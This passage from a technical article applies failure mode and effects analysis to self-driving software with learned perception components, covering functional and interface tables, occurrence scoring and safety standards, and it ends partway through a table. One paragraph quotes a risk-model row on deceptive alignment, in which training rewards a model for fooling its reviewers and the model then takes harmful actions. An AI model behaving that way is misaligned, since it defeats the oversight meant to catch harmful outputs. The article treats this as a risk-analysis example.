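# Interface, multiple-failure and dynamic extensions of failure mode and effects analysis for systems with machine learning

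## The single-failure table and how each extension changes it

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team of engineers divides a system into items, lists the ways each item can fail, and traces each failure to its effect on the whole system. They usually do this while the system is still being designed. They record the results in a table with one row for each way an item can fail. The Automotive Industry Action Group in the United States (AIAG, 2019) calls FMEA the car industry's most common method of risk analysis, and space agencies and defence ministries publish their own versions.

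The current international standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (IEC 60812:2018). It covers hardware, software, processes that include human action, and the interfaces between them. If a team also ranks the failures, at least by the severity of their consequences, the method is called failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA). Nearly all of the table's columns were already in the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980), better known as MIL-STD-1629A, although that standard excluded software.

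Software now performs many of the functions in a car or a spacecraft, and some of its components are learned, meaning that engineers fit their behaviour to data instead of writing explicit rules. Engineers have extended the single-failure table in several ways to cover such systems, the people who use them, and failures that occur together. Each extension drops one assumption of the original table.

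### A vehicle with six components

Consider a self-driving vehicle whose driving software has six components.

| Component | What it passes on | Learned or rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | Position and class of each object in the image, to the tracker | Learned |
| Radar detector | Position and speed of each object in the radar return, to the tracker | Learned |
| Tracker | One merged list of objects and their recent paths, to the motion predictor and the planner | Rule-based |
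| Motion predictor | A forecast path for each object, to the planner | Learned |
| Planner | A path and a target speed, to the brake controller | Rule-based |
| Brake controller | Pressure, to the brakes | Rule-based |

The table gives each component the same five failure modes: missing output, false output, wrong value, late output and frozen output (the component keeps repeating an old result). For the brake controller, these are no braking, uncommanded braking, braking that is too weak or too strong, late braking, and brakes that stay on. Six components with five modes each make 30 rows. The list is similar to, but simpler than, the checklist in the 1980 American standard, which runs from premature operation to degraded output. The five modes fit a brake controller better than a neural network, for which "missing output" could mean either that the detector produced nothing or that its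 list arrived on time but left out one pedestrian.

### One row, filled in

Here is the row for that absent pedestrian. The three scores are illustrative.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Camera detector |
| Function | Output the position and class of every road user in view |
| Failure mode | Missing output: no entry for a pedestrian who is in view |
| Cause | The training data contain few pedestrians in dark clothing at night |
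| Local effect | The list that goes to the tracker lacks the pedestrian |
| End effect | The vehicle does not brake and hits the pedestrian at full speed |
| Severity | 10 |
| Occurrence | 5 |
| Detection | 7 |
| Action | Collect night-time recordings, retrain, and test again on pedestrians at night |

A team following the 2019 handbook from AIAG and the German automotive association VDA fills in such a row roughly from top to bottom. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) sets out the handbook's seven steps. The first is planning. Structure analysis then identifies the item, function analysis identifies the function, and failure analysis links cause, mode and effect into a chain. Risk analysis produces the scores, optimisation produces the action, and the last step is a report.

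The failure mode is the way an item fails, and it is easy to confuse with its cause or effect. The missing entry is the failure mode, and the thin training data are its cause. The local effect is what the failure does to the item itself, and the end effect is what it does to the whole system.

The distinction depends on which level of the system is being analysed. In the European space standard ECSS-Q-ST-30-02C, *Failure modes, effects (and criticality) analysis (FMEA/FMECA)* (2009), the end effect in one table becomes a failure mode in the table one level up, and the lower failure mode becomes a cause there. For example, the camera supplier might write "network gives the pedestrian a low score" as its failure mode and "list lacks the pedestrian" as its end effect. The vehicle maker would then enter the incomplete list as a failure mode and the low score as its cause.

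The end effect in the row is severe but plausible. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) accepts that a perception component may occasionally miss an object, and gives the example of a vehicle that then does not respond and collides at full speed. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) applies FMEA to another failure mode of learned components, the misreading of road signs. For example, the software may classify a 60 km/h limit as 120, which would be a "wrong value" in this table.

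Severity, occurrence and detection are each scored from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. A high detection score means the failure is hard to catch in advance. The score does not measure whether a monitor would catch the failure on the road; the 2019 handbook has a supplementary form of FMEA for monitoring and system response.

Occurrence is hard to score for a learned component. In SaRS's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a British manual, ranks 4 to 6 correspond to a failure rate of 10⁻³, and the rank descriptions rely on experience with similar systems. Hardware engineers can often find records of such experience. A missed pedestrian, though, falls under what *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) calls insufficient performance, as distinct from random hardware failure. Its frequency depends on how often the vehicle meets people in dark clothing at night,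 so the 5 in the row is a guess about the vehicle's surroundings as well as the detector.

The traditional way to rank the rows is to multiply the three scores into a risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection = 10 × 5 × 7 = 350.

Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, objects that the product of the scores is meaningless because the scores are ordinal: they show order but not the distance between ranks. In an example from Quality Digest (2020), a failure that can kill (10 × 8 × 3) and one that causes a minor annoyance (3 × 8 × 10) both score 240. The AIAG-VDA handbook replaced the risk priority number with an Action Priority table, which gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

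SAE International (2021) has since introduced the action priority method in its own FMEA standard, J1739. Other standards still use the product. IEC added further ways of calculating it in 2018, and ECSS multiplies three scores, each from 1 to 4, for processes such as assembly or launch preparation. For hazards that arise between components, the choice of method matters less than the intensity of the debate suggests, because both methods only rank rows already in the table, so a hazard without a row gets no priority.

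### One failure at a time

The single-failure assumption does the most to determine what gets a row in the table. ECSS instructs the analyst to assume that each item failure is the only failure in the product, and states that the method is "not adapted to assess combination of failures". IEC's *Analysis techniques for system reliability* (2006), since superseded, describes the same limit: because the analyst treats each failure mode as independent, the procedure is unsuitable for failures that depend on one another or follow from a sequence of events. For such failures, IEC pointed readers to other methods, such as fault tree analysis.

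This rule suits FMEA's original purpose. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* guidance, the method is primarily used to verify that the failure of a single component cannot cause a catastrophe. The rule also keeps the work manageable. A team can complete thirty rows in a few days, but thirty failure modes form 435 pairs.

However, the end effect in the missing-pedestrian row strictly needs something else to go wrong too. If only the camera detector fails, the radar detector still works, the tracker receives the pedestrian's detection from it, and the vehicle may well brake. Under ECSS, analysts assign severity as though no backup existed and then add a suffix. The row would carry severity 1, which is the catastrophic end of the ECSS scale (the automotive scale runs the other way), and the suffix R, for redundancy. The R means that the consequence can occur only after all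 the redundant items have failed. It shows that a combination of failures matters, but at this stage the analysts have not worked out how the second detector might fail, or whether the same dark street would defeat both.

The US Department of Defense's 1980 standard went further by requiring the analyst to add a second failure wherever a single failure is undetectable, and to check whether the two together could be catastrophic or critical. A missed pedestrian is close to undetectable, because the camera detector sends its list on time and in the right format, no error flag is raised, and only a comparison with the radar would reveal the omission. For learned components, this requirement would therefore apply to many rows of the single-failure table, and each of those rows would have to include a second failure.

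### Three kinds of interaction hazard

An interaction hazard is a source of harm that arises from how components combine, and it can arise even when every component meets its specification. Three kinds need separate treatment because a method that finds one may be useless for finding another.

An error in one component can pass across an interface to the next. Suppose the camera detector places a pedestrian one metre to the side, on the pavement, when she is in the road. The tracker follows the wrong position, the motion predictor predicts that she will walk along the pavement, and the planner does not slow the vehicle. Only the detector has failed, so the plain table can hold this case, and ECSS does have analysts identify failure modes that can propagate to neighbouring functions. But the effect depends on the receiver as much as the sender. A tracker that averages over several images will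 smooth away a single bad position but not a steady error of one metre, so an engineer who knows only the detector cannot fill in the effect columns correctly.

Several failures can also occur together. For example, both detectors may miss the same pedestrian, when detection by either one would have made the vehicle brake. This may be a coincidence, or the failures may have a common cause, which is one condition that makes several failures occur together, such as training both detectors on recordings from the same daytime drives. The single-failure assumption excludes this pair of failures from the table. If they have a common cause, it also makes the system look safer than it is, because each detector's row lists the other detector as compensating for the failure.

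Harm can occur even when no component fails. Suppose the specification allows each component 100 milliseconds to produce its output. The signal passes through five components between the camera image and brake pressure, so the vehicle may react half a second after the image, and at 50 km/h it travels about seven metres in that time. If the planner's stopping calculation allows for only 0.2 seconds of delay, the vehicle stops about four metres too far along, even though every component is within its limit. This is a design error, but none of the 30 rows describes it, because each row starts from a component that fails to meet its specification.

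### What each extension drops

The plain table rests on five assumptions, some firmer than others. The item is usually a physical part, but ECSS and the Department of Defense also allow a functional FMEA, in which the rows are failures of functions, and ECSS allows only this kind for software. Each row stays within the boundary of one component. IEC noted in 2006 that a hardware FMEA normally leaves people out, and ECSS includes human error in a product's table only if the customer asks for it and human performance matters to the mission. The 2018 edition of the IEC standard relaxes the assumptions about item, boundary and user in its stated scope, which covers hardware, software, human action and their interfaces "in any combination". That phrase refers to the subjects of an analysis and does not lift the restriction to one failure at a time.

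The restrictions on the number of failures and on time are harder to relax. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, lists both among the limits of the method itself, which it calls unsuited to system dynamics, the time dimension and logical combinations. The standard method does take some account of time, since ECSS has analysts flag any failure that takes longer to detect and correct than to do irreversible damage. But the effect columns still record what an engineer expects to happen, and engineers can be wrong about that even for one failure in a fairly simple machine. In *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025) simulated 13 realistic faults in an e-bike, and for five of them the effects did not match what the engineers had expected. This is a small sample from one product, but an e-bike has no learned motion predictor, and it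 would be surprising if expectations were more reliable for a vehicle that has one.

In model-based FMEA, a computer derives the table from a machine-readable model of the system. Automation alone drops none of the five assumptions, but it lets a team produce more rows.

| Assumption | In the plain table | Extension that drops it | What the analyst examines instead | Interaction hazard within reach |
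|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Each row starts from a part | Functional FMEA | Failures of a function, whatever carries it out | None directly, but learned components get usable rows |
| Boundary | Each failure lies inside one component | Interface FMEA | Failures of what passes between two components | Errors passed across an interface, and some mismatches with no failed component |
| User | People stay outside the table | Use-related FMEA | Errors a person can make at each step of use | Errors passed between a person and the system |
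| Number of failures | Each failure is the only one present | Double-failure matrix, and larger combinations | The joint effect of two or more failure modes | Several failures together |
| Time | An engineer writes down one expected effect | Dynamic FMEA | The behaviour of the running system after an injected fault | Errors that build up or fade as they spread, and delays that add up |

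## Functional FMEA when the function is learned from data

In a functional FMEA, analysts list the functions the system must perform and ask how each could fail, before anyone has identified which circuit or line of code would cause the failure.

ECSS has good reason to allow only this kind of FMEA for software. Engineers have records of how capacitors fail and how often, so they can list those failures in advance. Code doesn't wear out as a capacitor does. If a line is wrong, it has been wrong since its release, and an engineer who knew which line it was would correct it rather than list it in the FMEA. The team can still list in advance how the program's output might depart from what the rest of the system needs.

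The argument is stronger for a neural network. Training adjusts millions of weights, and engineers can rarely identify the ones that detect pedestrians. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined how the car industry's functional safety standard applies to machine learning. They note that even if someone extracts units with distinct functions from a trained network, this structure emerged during training and can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain on slightly different data. A table of failing weights would therefore be out of date after every retraining, while the team could keep the rows in a table of failing functions and would only have to score them again.

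This works only if the system has separate functions. If one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, there is no separate detector or tracker, leaving only the functions of the whole vehicle to analyse. Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard not encourage such designs.

### Writing the rows

A functional FMEA starts by defining the function and the performance it needs. "Detect pedestrians" is too vague. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, lists what this requirement leaves open: which characteristics make something a pedestrian, at what distance and degree of occlusion the system must detect one, and how many consecutive misclassifications it can tolerate. A usable requirement for the camera detector (with invented figures) might be to report, within 100 milliseconds of each image, every road user who is within 60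 metres and at least half visible, with the right class and a position accurate to half a metre.

Burton writes a requirement of this kind as a contract. For every input i,

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)),

where M(i) is the system's output, A stands for the assumptions about the input (within 60 metres, half visible) and G for the guarantees about the output (on the list, on time, accurate). A failure mode is then a way for G to be false while A is true. If the list leaves out a pedestrian who is 80 metres away, the detector has not failed.

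The analysts next apply guide words, each of which prompts them to consider one kind of departure. The chemical industry developed the technique for its hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), applying words such as "more" and "less" to the flow in a pipe, and engineers adapted it in the 1990s to data flowing through computers. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, give three prompts for functions: omission (the system does not perform the function when it should), commission (it performs the function when it should not) and incorrect (it performs the function wrongly). Here "incorrect" becomes "wrong value", and "early" and "late" cover timing. The resulting failure modes match the five in the plain table, except that "early" is new and frozen output becomes a case of "late", since a repeated list is out of date.

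For each departure, the team traces the effect up to the vehicle, looks for causes, and lists the controls that would prevent or detect it.

| Guide word | What the camera detector does | Effect if nothing compensates | Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves a pedestrian off the list | The vehicle does not brake and hits her | Few night-time pedestrians in the training data | Comparison with the radar detector |
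| Commission | Lists a pedestrian who is not there | The vehicle brakes hard and the car behind runs into it | A poster or reflection that resembles the training images | A check that the object persists and moves plausibly |
| Early | Reports a person far beyond 60 metres | The vehicle slows for no reason | A low threshold for small, distant shapes | A distance limit before the vehicle reacts |
| Late | Delivers the list after 100 milliseconds, or first lists the pedestrian when she is close | Braking starts too late | An overloaded processor, or a network that recognises only large figures | A timer on the output; tests at every distance |
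| Wrong value | Gives the wrong class or position | The vehicle predicts the wrong path for her | Training images with wrong labels | Comparison with the radar position |

The "late" row covers two different failures. The first is a delay caused by an overloaded processor, which a timer can detect. The second occurs when the network recognises a pedestrian only once she fills much of the image. A timer cannot detect this failure because every list still arrives on schedule. Molloy and McDermid use "late" in the second sense for the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle's software recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 17 metres in that time.

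The same software had reclassified her repeatedly in the preceding seconds, and none of the five guide words describes that well. Molloy and McDermid returned to the longer HAZOP list and arrived at ten guide words for cameras with machine learning, including "intermittent" for an object that appears in some images and not in others. Strictly, this is a series of omissions, but an analyst who looks at omissions one at a time may never notice the series. A longer list has more overlap, however, and Molloy and McDermid admit that several of their words describe much the same false positives and false negatives.

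A filled-in row also doesn't show whether the failure is hazardous. In one of Molloy and McDermid's examples, a Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck, which they consider unlikely to be dangerous because the false truck disappears as the car moves on. In another, a Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, which might make the car slow down where no other driver expects it to. The guide word does little to distinguish these cases, so analysts need to know the road and the rest of the system, including how the planner reacts.

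They also choose the level at which to state a function. They could state one function for both detectors together, such as telling the tracker about every road user. An omission at this level means that the camera and the radar have both missed the pedestrian, so the table now has a row for the double failure that the single-failure rule excludes. But the procedure does not help them work out how the two misses might happen together, or how likely that is.

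### Occurrence needs a stated condition

An occurrence rank suits a part that fails at random times. A brake hose that bursts once in a million hours does so at roughly that rate whether it is Tuesday or Sunday. The camera detector fails on particular inputs. Show it the same image again and it will normally make the same mistake again, so its failure rate is a property of the detector and of the images it meets:

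failure rate = Σ P(c) × P(failure | c),

where the sum runs over operating conditions c that do not overlap, P(c) is the share of pedestrian encounters that fall under condition c, and P(failure | c) is the miss rate within it.

The omission row, split by condition, might look like this. The numbers are again invented.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Contribution to the total | Likely cause | Does comparison with the radar help? |
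|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, dry, fully visible | 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00008 | Unusual posture or clothing | Yes |
| Night, dry, fully visible | 12% | 1 in 500 | 0.00024 | Few such images in training | Yes, radar needs no light |
| Rain, fully visible | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00005 | Drops on the lens | Mostly |
| Up to half hidden, any light or weather | 3% | 1 in 50 | 0.00060 | Training images show whole bodies | Less, the obstacle may block the radar too |
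| All encounters | 100% | About 1 in 1,000 | 0.00097 | | |

A rate of 1 in 1,000 falls in ranks 4 to 6 of the SaRS manual, so the single 5 in the original row looks right. If the same detector is used in a fleet of night-time delivery vans, where 77% of encounters happen on dry nights and 15% in dry daylight, the total miss rate rises to about 1 in 450, even though the model's weights are unchanged. The single rank also does not show that more than half of the misses come from 3% of the encounters, the same ones in which the radar helps least.

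In Burton's general formulation, a system is acceptably safe if the probability that it keeps its guarantees, given that the assumptions hold, meets an acceptance criterion, with every input weighted by how often it occurs in operation. For autonomous driving, no one can fully know those weights, so engineers count failures in a test set instead. This treats every test input as equally likely, and the result depends on whether the test set resembles real driving conditions.

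Splitting the row makes the scores meaningful but requires more testing. To show with 95% confidence that a miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 independent encounters with no misses. It needs that many in rain for the rain row and at night for the night row. Successive frames of one pedestrian do not count as independent encounters. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) points to the need for driving datasets that cover different weather, seasons and times of day, and include conditions that badly degrade perception. Such data will be scarce for a hidden pedestrian in rain at night.

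Operating conditions also add rows to the table. Night, rain and occlusion are yes-or-no conditions that can coincide, so they make eight cases. Applying five guide words to each case takes the camera detector from five rows to 40. Each further yes-or-no condition doubles the number of rows and multiplies the combinations of failures that a later analysis would have to consider.

Molloy and McDermid warn of a "combinatorial explosion", and their own tables show that splitting rows doesn't always add information. They split each deviation of a lane-centring function by three types of road, so the five guide words for recognising the drivable area produce 15 cases. For two of the guide words, the consequence depends on the road. A car that mistakes something else for its lane may end up on the hard shoulder of a motorway, or on the pavement in a city. For the other three, the entries for the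 second and third road types are only ditto marks. A sensible rule is to split a row only where the effect, the control or the score changes. By that rule, the rain row above could probably be merged with the daylight row, but the row for hidden pedestrians has to stay.

### Whether a learned component fails differently

Salay and colleagues argue that the failure analysis of a learned component is no different from that of programmed software and that the existing recommendations of ISO 26262 apply, which would spare analysts much of this trouble. They distinguish faults from failure modes. Some faults exist only in learned components, such as defects in the training set, the learning algorithm or the layout of the network. (A neuron that randomly changes its connections, by contrast, is an ordinary fault in the software that runs the network.) But they argue that these faults can only raise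 the component's error rate, and so cause one kind of failure, an incorrect output for some input. Most failures of programmed software have the same form.

This is right about the guide words, since the five rows for the camera detector would be the same if programmers had written the detector by hand. Hand-written code also has the same problem with occurrence, because a bug also causes failures on particular inputs. The difference is that programmers expect to remove a bug once they have found it, whereas Salay and colleagues themselves say that engineers must assume a learned component will periodically fail.

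The claim holds less well when errors come in runs. Suppose the tracker drops a pedestrian after five consecutive images in which the detector misses her, and the detector misses her in 1% of images overall. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in any given five consecutive images is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If the misses all occur on one dark street, where the detector misses her in every image, the tracker is certain to lose her there. The error rate is 1% in both cases. Burton draws the same distinction between sporadic errors, which later processing can filter out, and consecutive ones, which are harder to detect. The example shows that "incorrect output for some input" is too coarse a failure mode for an analyst to fill in the effect column. It doesn't show that learned components are unique, since a hand-written detector could also fail on a run of similar images.

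The same 2017 paper raises a second difficulty. An output is incorrect only by comparison with what the component should have done, and ISO 26262 assumes that a specification states this completely. A training set cannot replace that specification because it is necessarily incomplete, and Salay and colleagues doubt that rules can ever fully define a category such as "pedestrian". If the requirement does not specify whether a person on a mobility scooter is a pedestrian, two analysts can disagree about whether the detector has failed. The paper proposes partial specification as a remedy. For example, a rule that pedestrians are under nine feet tall would filter out some false detections, but it would not help with pedestrians the detector misses.

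The gap also affects the controls. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) calculates how many of the software methods recommended by ISO 26262 remain usable for learned components, giving double weight to the highly recommended ones. Without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods become unusable, even if people can interpret the component. With a specification but no way to interpret the component, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods, which include inspections and walk-throughs. Listing "code review" in the control column for a learned component therefore adds very little to the analysis.

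Confidence scores are the hardest case for the claim. Most detectors attach a score to each object, which downstream software uses to decide how seriously to take the object. Burton requires that about 80% of objects with a score of 0.8 be real. If only 60% are, the detector is overconfident. No single output is incorrect, however, since a score of 0.8 is compatible with the object being present or absent. The failure exists only across many outputs, so it does not fit the description "an incorrect output for some input". Programmed software that estimates probabilities could have the same defect, but few of the programs for which engineers developed FMEA estimated probabilities. Molloy and McDermid add that learned models are often overconfident on inputs that were rare in training, where a low score would be most useful.

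The claim holds for the list of failure modes, except for confidence, but much less well for the other FMEA columns. Effects depend on how errors cluster, occurrence depends on the conditions, and the usual controls rely on a specification.

### Published tables, 2022 to 2025

Burton's table for pedestrian detection, an excerpt from a larger analysis, departs from the standard columns and has no scores. For each error class, it lists an underlying insufficiency, a cause, and measures for design and for operation. Most measures come with a metric that engineers can test against a target.

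| Error class | Insufficiency | Measure in design | Measure in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect classification | Lack of generalisation | Balanced training set | None |
| Incorrect classification | Unreliable confidence values | Temperature scaling, which rescales the network's scores | None |
| False negatives | Lack of robustness to small changes in the image | Training on deliberately perturbed images | Robustness certificates |
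| False negatives | Lack of generalisation | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
| False positives | Lack of generalisation after the inputs have shifted | None | Detection of inputs unlike the training data |

Replacing occurrence ranks with metrics is an improvement because a team can measure the coverage of a training set but can't measure a rank of 5. The empty cells are also useful because they show where operation offers no control, as for incorrect classification, and design must provide all of it. Burton treats this as a trade-off in which engineers can tune the detector to accept more false positives and miss fewer pedestrians, if later checks remove most of the false positives.

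*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) keeps the traditional scores and applies a method from radiation oncology to a simplified hospital workflow, in which a model marks organs or tumours on a scan and a physician interprets the result. Occurrence scores run from 1 (below 0.01%) to 10 (above 5%). Detection scores depend on the chance that a failure goes unnoticed, and run from 1 (below 0.01%) to 10 (above 20%). The paper's table lists three causes of a faulty prediction: hardware failure (1 × 5 × 1 = 5), unsuitable input (2 × 5 × 3 = 30) and a model that is not robust (3 × 8 × 10 = 240).

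Mercolli and colleagues warn against using these values as a reference. They chose the 3 because they expected no deliberately crafted inputs and thought that ordinary variation in the scans would cause the model little difficulty. The rating depends heavily on these assumptions about operating conditions but does not record them. In their own experiment, a network that outlined livers well on ordinary test scans did clearly worse after they altered a scan so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The 10 for detection is also conditional, and they would lower it in a second round because harm requires the physician to overlook the error too.

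More recent work has applied the format to general-purpose AI, though so far only in outline. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give an illustrative row for an alignment mechanism, such as training a model on human ratings of its outputs. The failure mode is "deceptive alignment occurs", the cause is that training rewards outputs that trick the reviewers, and the effect is that the system takes harmful actions nobody asked for. They rate severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low.

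The row omits the first step of the functional procedure, stating what the mechanism has to do. If the function were "rate harmful outputs below harmless ones", the guide word "commission" would yield a narrower failure mode, in which a harmful output that fooled the reviewer gets a high rating. A team could look for this failure by planting known harmful outputs among the ones that reviewers see. The row also rates occurrence as "low" without specifying which tasks the system performs and how closely people can check them, which makes the rating hard to interpret.

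### Insufficient performance without a fault

In the missing-pedestrian row, the camera works and the software runs as its engineers intended, but the detector is not good enough at night. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from functional insufficiencies like this one and from foreseeable misuse, under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). An insufficiency can exist in a system for years before a triggering condition, such as an unlit street, causes it to lead to a hazard.

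This suggests splitting the FMEA's cause column into two, one for the insufficiency (for example, "the detector has learned too little about people in dark clothing") and one for the triggering condition ("a pedestrian in dark clothing on an unlit street"). The insufficiency is always present, so only the triggering condition has a frequency, and the occurrence rank should be based on it. A rank is not enough for ISO 21448, which requires quantitative acceptance criteria, such as a maximum rate of harmful events, and validation targets that testing has to meet.

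ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, works alongside both standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) places the AI system and its models under ISO/PAS 8800, which adds AI-related safety requirements to the ISO 26262 development cycle. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), the specification also emphasises a two-way link between each of these requirements and the data requirements. The action in the pedestrian row, to collect night-time recordings, would become a data requirement that an auditor can trace back to the hazard. Anyone who modifies the AI system after release needs a new approval for it.

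Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm apply this to a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A learned component decides whether the car is on a suitable road. The hazard is a commission, in which the component places the car on the motorway when it is on a similar road alongside, and the driver accepts the offer of hands-free driving. Under ISO 26262, the hazard gets the lowest rating, partly because the driver remains responsible, and needs no special safety measures. Under ISO 21448, the team must assess the residual risk because the same severity and controllability ratings are both above zero. A company that looked only at the ISO 26262 rating would have left the component out of its safety analysis.

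They derive requirements for the component from this hazard as a proof of concept, and several specify operating conditions, which an occurrence rank does not. For example, accuracy may vary by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas and between wet and dry roads. Error rates can easily mislead even in these requirements. One requires at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours, and another requires the component to compute its confidence at least five times a second. If it also classifies at that rate, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99% accuracy permits 1,800 errors. The two limits are compatible only if one false classification can last for many images, and 1,800 errors in a row would mean six minutes on the wrong road with the feature available.

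Where neither more data nor a better network reduces the risk enough, the remaining control is a monitor that runs alongside the learned component. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes one that enforces explicit limits on the component's behaviour and puts the system into a safe state when it detects a failure. Under ISO 26262, engineers could then argue for the safety of the monitor, which they can verify, instead of the network. The strength of that argument depends on the share of failures the monitor detects, which Burton recommends establishing separately for each class of error. For example, a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images may detect failures caused by snow in a city where it rarely snows, but it will do little to catch the network missing a pedestrian in a dark coat, because the rest of the image is an ordinary street at night.

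## Interface FMEA between perception and planning

The functional table for the camera detector stops at its output, but the effects of a failure depend on what the tracker and the planner do with that output. The rows of an interface FMEA are failures in what passes between two components, such as a list that arrives late or a distance in the wrong units.

Car makers have used interface FMEA for years. AIAG's *FMEA Reference Manual* (2008) listed the interface as a level of design analysis, alongside the system, subsystem and component. PTC's *Approaches to FMEAs*, a software vendor's help page, advises teams to start as soon as they have decided how the components connect, and to develop failure modes for each type of connection, from hydraulic lines to software.

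Interface FMEA is attractive for learned components mainly because the analysis can begin without a list of causes. A list of objects can be wrong in only a few ways, whatever happens inside the neural network. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that very different attacks on a vehicle's sensors have similar results. False laser echoes, objects built to fool several sensors at once and disturbances to the vehicle's motion data all lead to false, missed or misplaced objects.

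### Forerunners in missiles and spacecraft

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes an early version of interface FMEA called fault hazard analysis. It was meant for projects in which many organisations build the parts and one puts them together, and engineers first used it usefully on the Minuteman III missile programme. Most of the form's eight columns match those of an ordinary FMEA, but the effect column follows the fault only as far as a relevant interface, and there are two extra columns. One names the upstream component that could command or initiate the fault. The other lists outside conditions to which the component is sensitive, with the levels at which they begin to matter.

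In the planner's table for the example vehicle, a row might list the failure "does not brake for a pedestrian", with "tracker omits the pedestrian from its list" in the upstream column. The planner's supplier can write this without knowing how the detectors work. The company that assembles the vehicle can then check whether the tracker's table includes the same omission, and ask why if it doesn't.

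One of the handbook's authors saw the need for this as a young draughtsman on minesweepers, where separate groups drew the hull, the wiring and the plumbing. In their combined drawings of one compartment, a drain from the deck above kept the door from opening properly. Vesely and colleagues also advise analysts not to split a control system into pieces, because interface problems often lie there. A self-driving vehicle's software is a control system that companies routinely divide between teams or suppliers.

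The other forerunner is the hardware-software interaction analysis that ECSS requires alongside the ordinary FMEA table. For each relevant hardware failure, the analyst records which signal alerts the software, how the software responds, and how that response affects the rest of the product. A checklist includes whether the software could overstress the hardware or cause a second failure, and whether the time available for a response is limited.

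The checklist's questions still apply when the detector replaces the hardware and the planner replaces the software. The planner can receive an error signal when a camera goes dark, but it receives none when the detector misses a pedestrian. In that case, the next question on the checklist is whether any other available information would reveal the failure, and radar data might. However, the ECSS analysis starts only from hardware failures, so it would not include the missed pedestrian.

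### The interface matrix

The team lists the components as both the rows and the columns of a square table. Each cell records what the row's component sends to the column's component.

| From / to | Camera detector | Radar detector | Tracker | Motion predictor | Planner | Brake controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | – | | Objects in the image | | | |
| Radar detector | | – | Objects in the radar return | | | |
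| Tracker | | | – | Object list | Object list | |
| Motion predictor | | | | – | Forecast paths | |
| Planner | | | | | – | Path and target speed |
| Brake controller | Tilt under braking | Tilt under braking | | | | – |

A matrix of six components has 30 off-diagonal cells, eight of which are filled here. Twenty components would give 380 cells, but only filled cells produce rows in the FMEA, so the work grows with the number of connections. Accendo Reliability's *FMEA Q and A* links every interface to one function in the design FMEA, even the bolt between the caliper and the pad of a bicycle brake.

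The bottom row covers the car's nose dipping as it brakes, which a diagram of the software would not show. ECSS has analysts consider physical effects like this one, in which parts affect each other through vibration, heat or movement. Suppose the camera sits 1.4 metres above the road and the detector estimates distance from where a person's feet touch the ground. If the nose dips by one degree and nothing corrects for it, a pedestrian 30 metres away appears to be 48 metres away. The planner may then ease off the brakes even though every component works as specified.

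### What the sender guarantees

For each message, the team writes down what the receiver may rely on. The table shows an example, with invented figures, for the object list that the tracker sends to the planner.

| Part of the message | Guarantee | What can happen if nobody writes it down |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Every road user within 60 metres and at least half visible appears exactly once, with a number, a class and a recent path | The tracker sends an empty list while it restarts, and the planner treats the road as empty |
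| Units | Metres and metres per second | The tracker sends speeds in kilometres per hour |
| Reference frame | Distances start at the front bumper | The tracker measures from the camera, two metres further back, so everything seems two metres further away |
| Timing | The time stamp gives the moment of the image, and the list arrives within 200 milliseconds of it | The tracker stamps the moment of sending, so an old list looks new |
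| Uncertainty | The true position lies within the stated margin in 95% of cases | The planner treats the margin as a worst case |

Every hazard in the right-hand column could arise even if both teams met their own specifications. The single-failure table cannot include these hazards because no component has failed. They are easy to correct at this stage, because the fix is usually a sentence in a document.

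In its guidance on software FMEA, NASA tells analysts to write down every assumption, for example about how fast data will arrive at an interface, and to show it to people outside their own field. If the assumption is wrong, someone will usually object. The guidance also lists faults to look for, including data that change faster than the receiver samples them and two values for the same thing within a short time. In the example vehicle, the camera and the radar may report the same pedestrian at positions a metre apart, so the tracker needs a rule for deciding whether the reports describe one person or two.

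### Seven failures of the object list

Most of the rows below come from applying the guide words from the functional analysis. The identity and class rows require comparing successive lists, because each list may look correct on its own.

| Failure | Example | Effect in the planner | Can the planner detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | A pedestrian in dark clothing is not on the list | It does not brake | No, unless she was on an earlier list |
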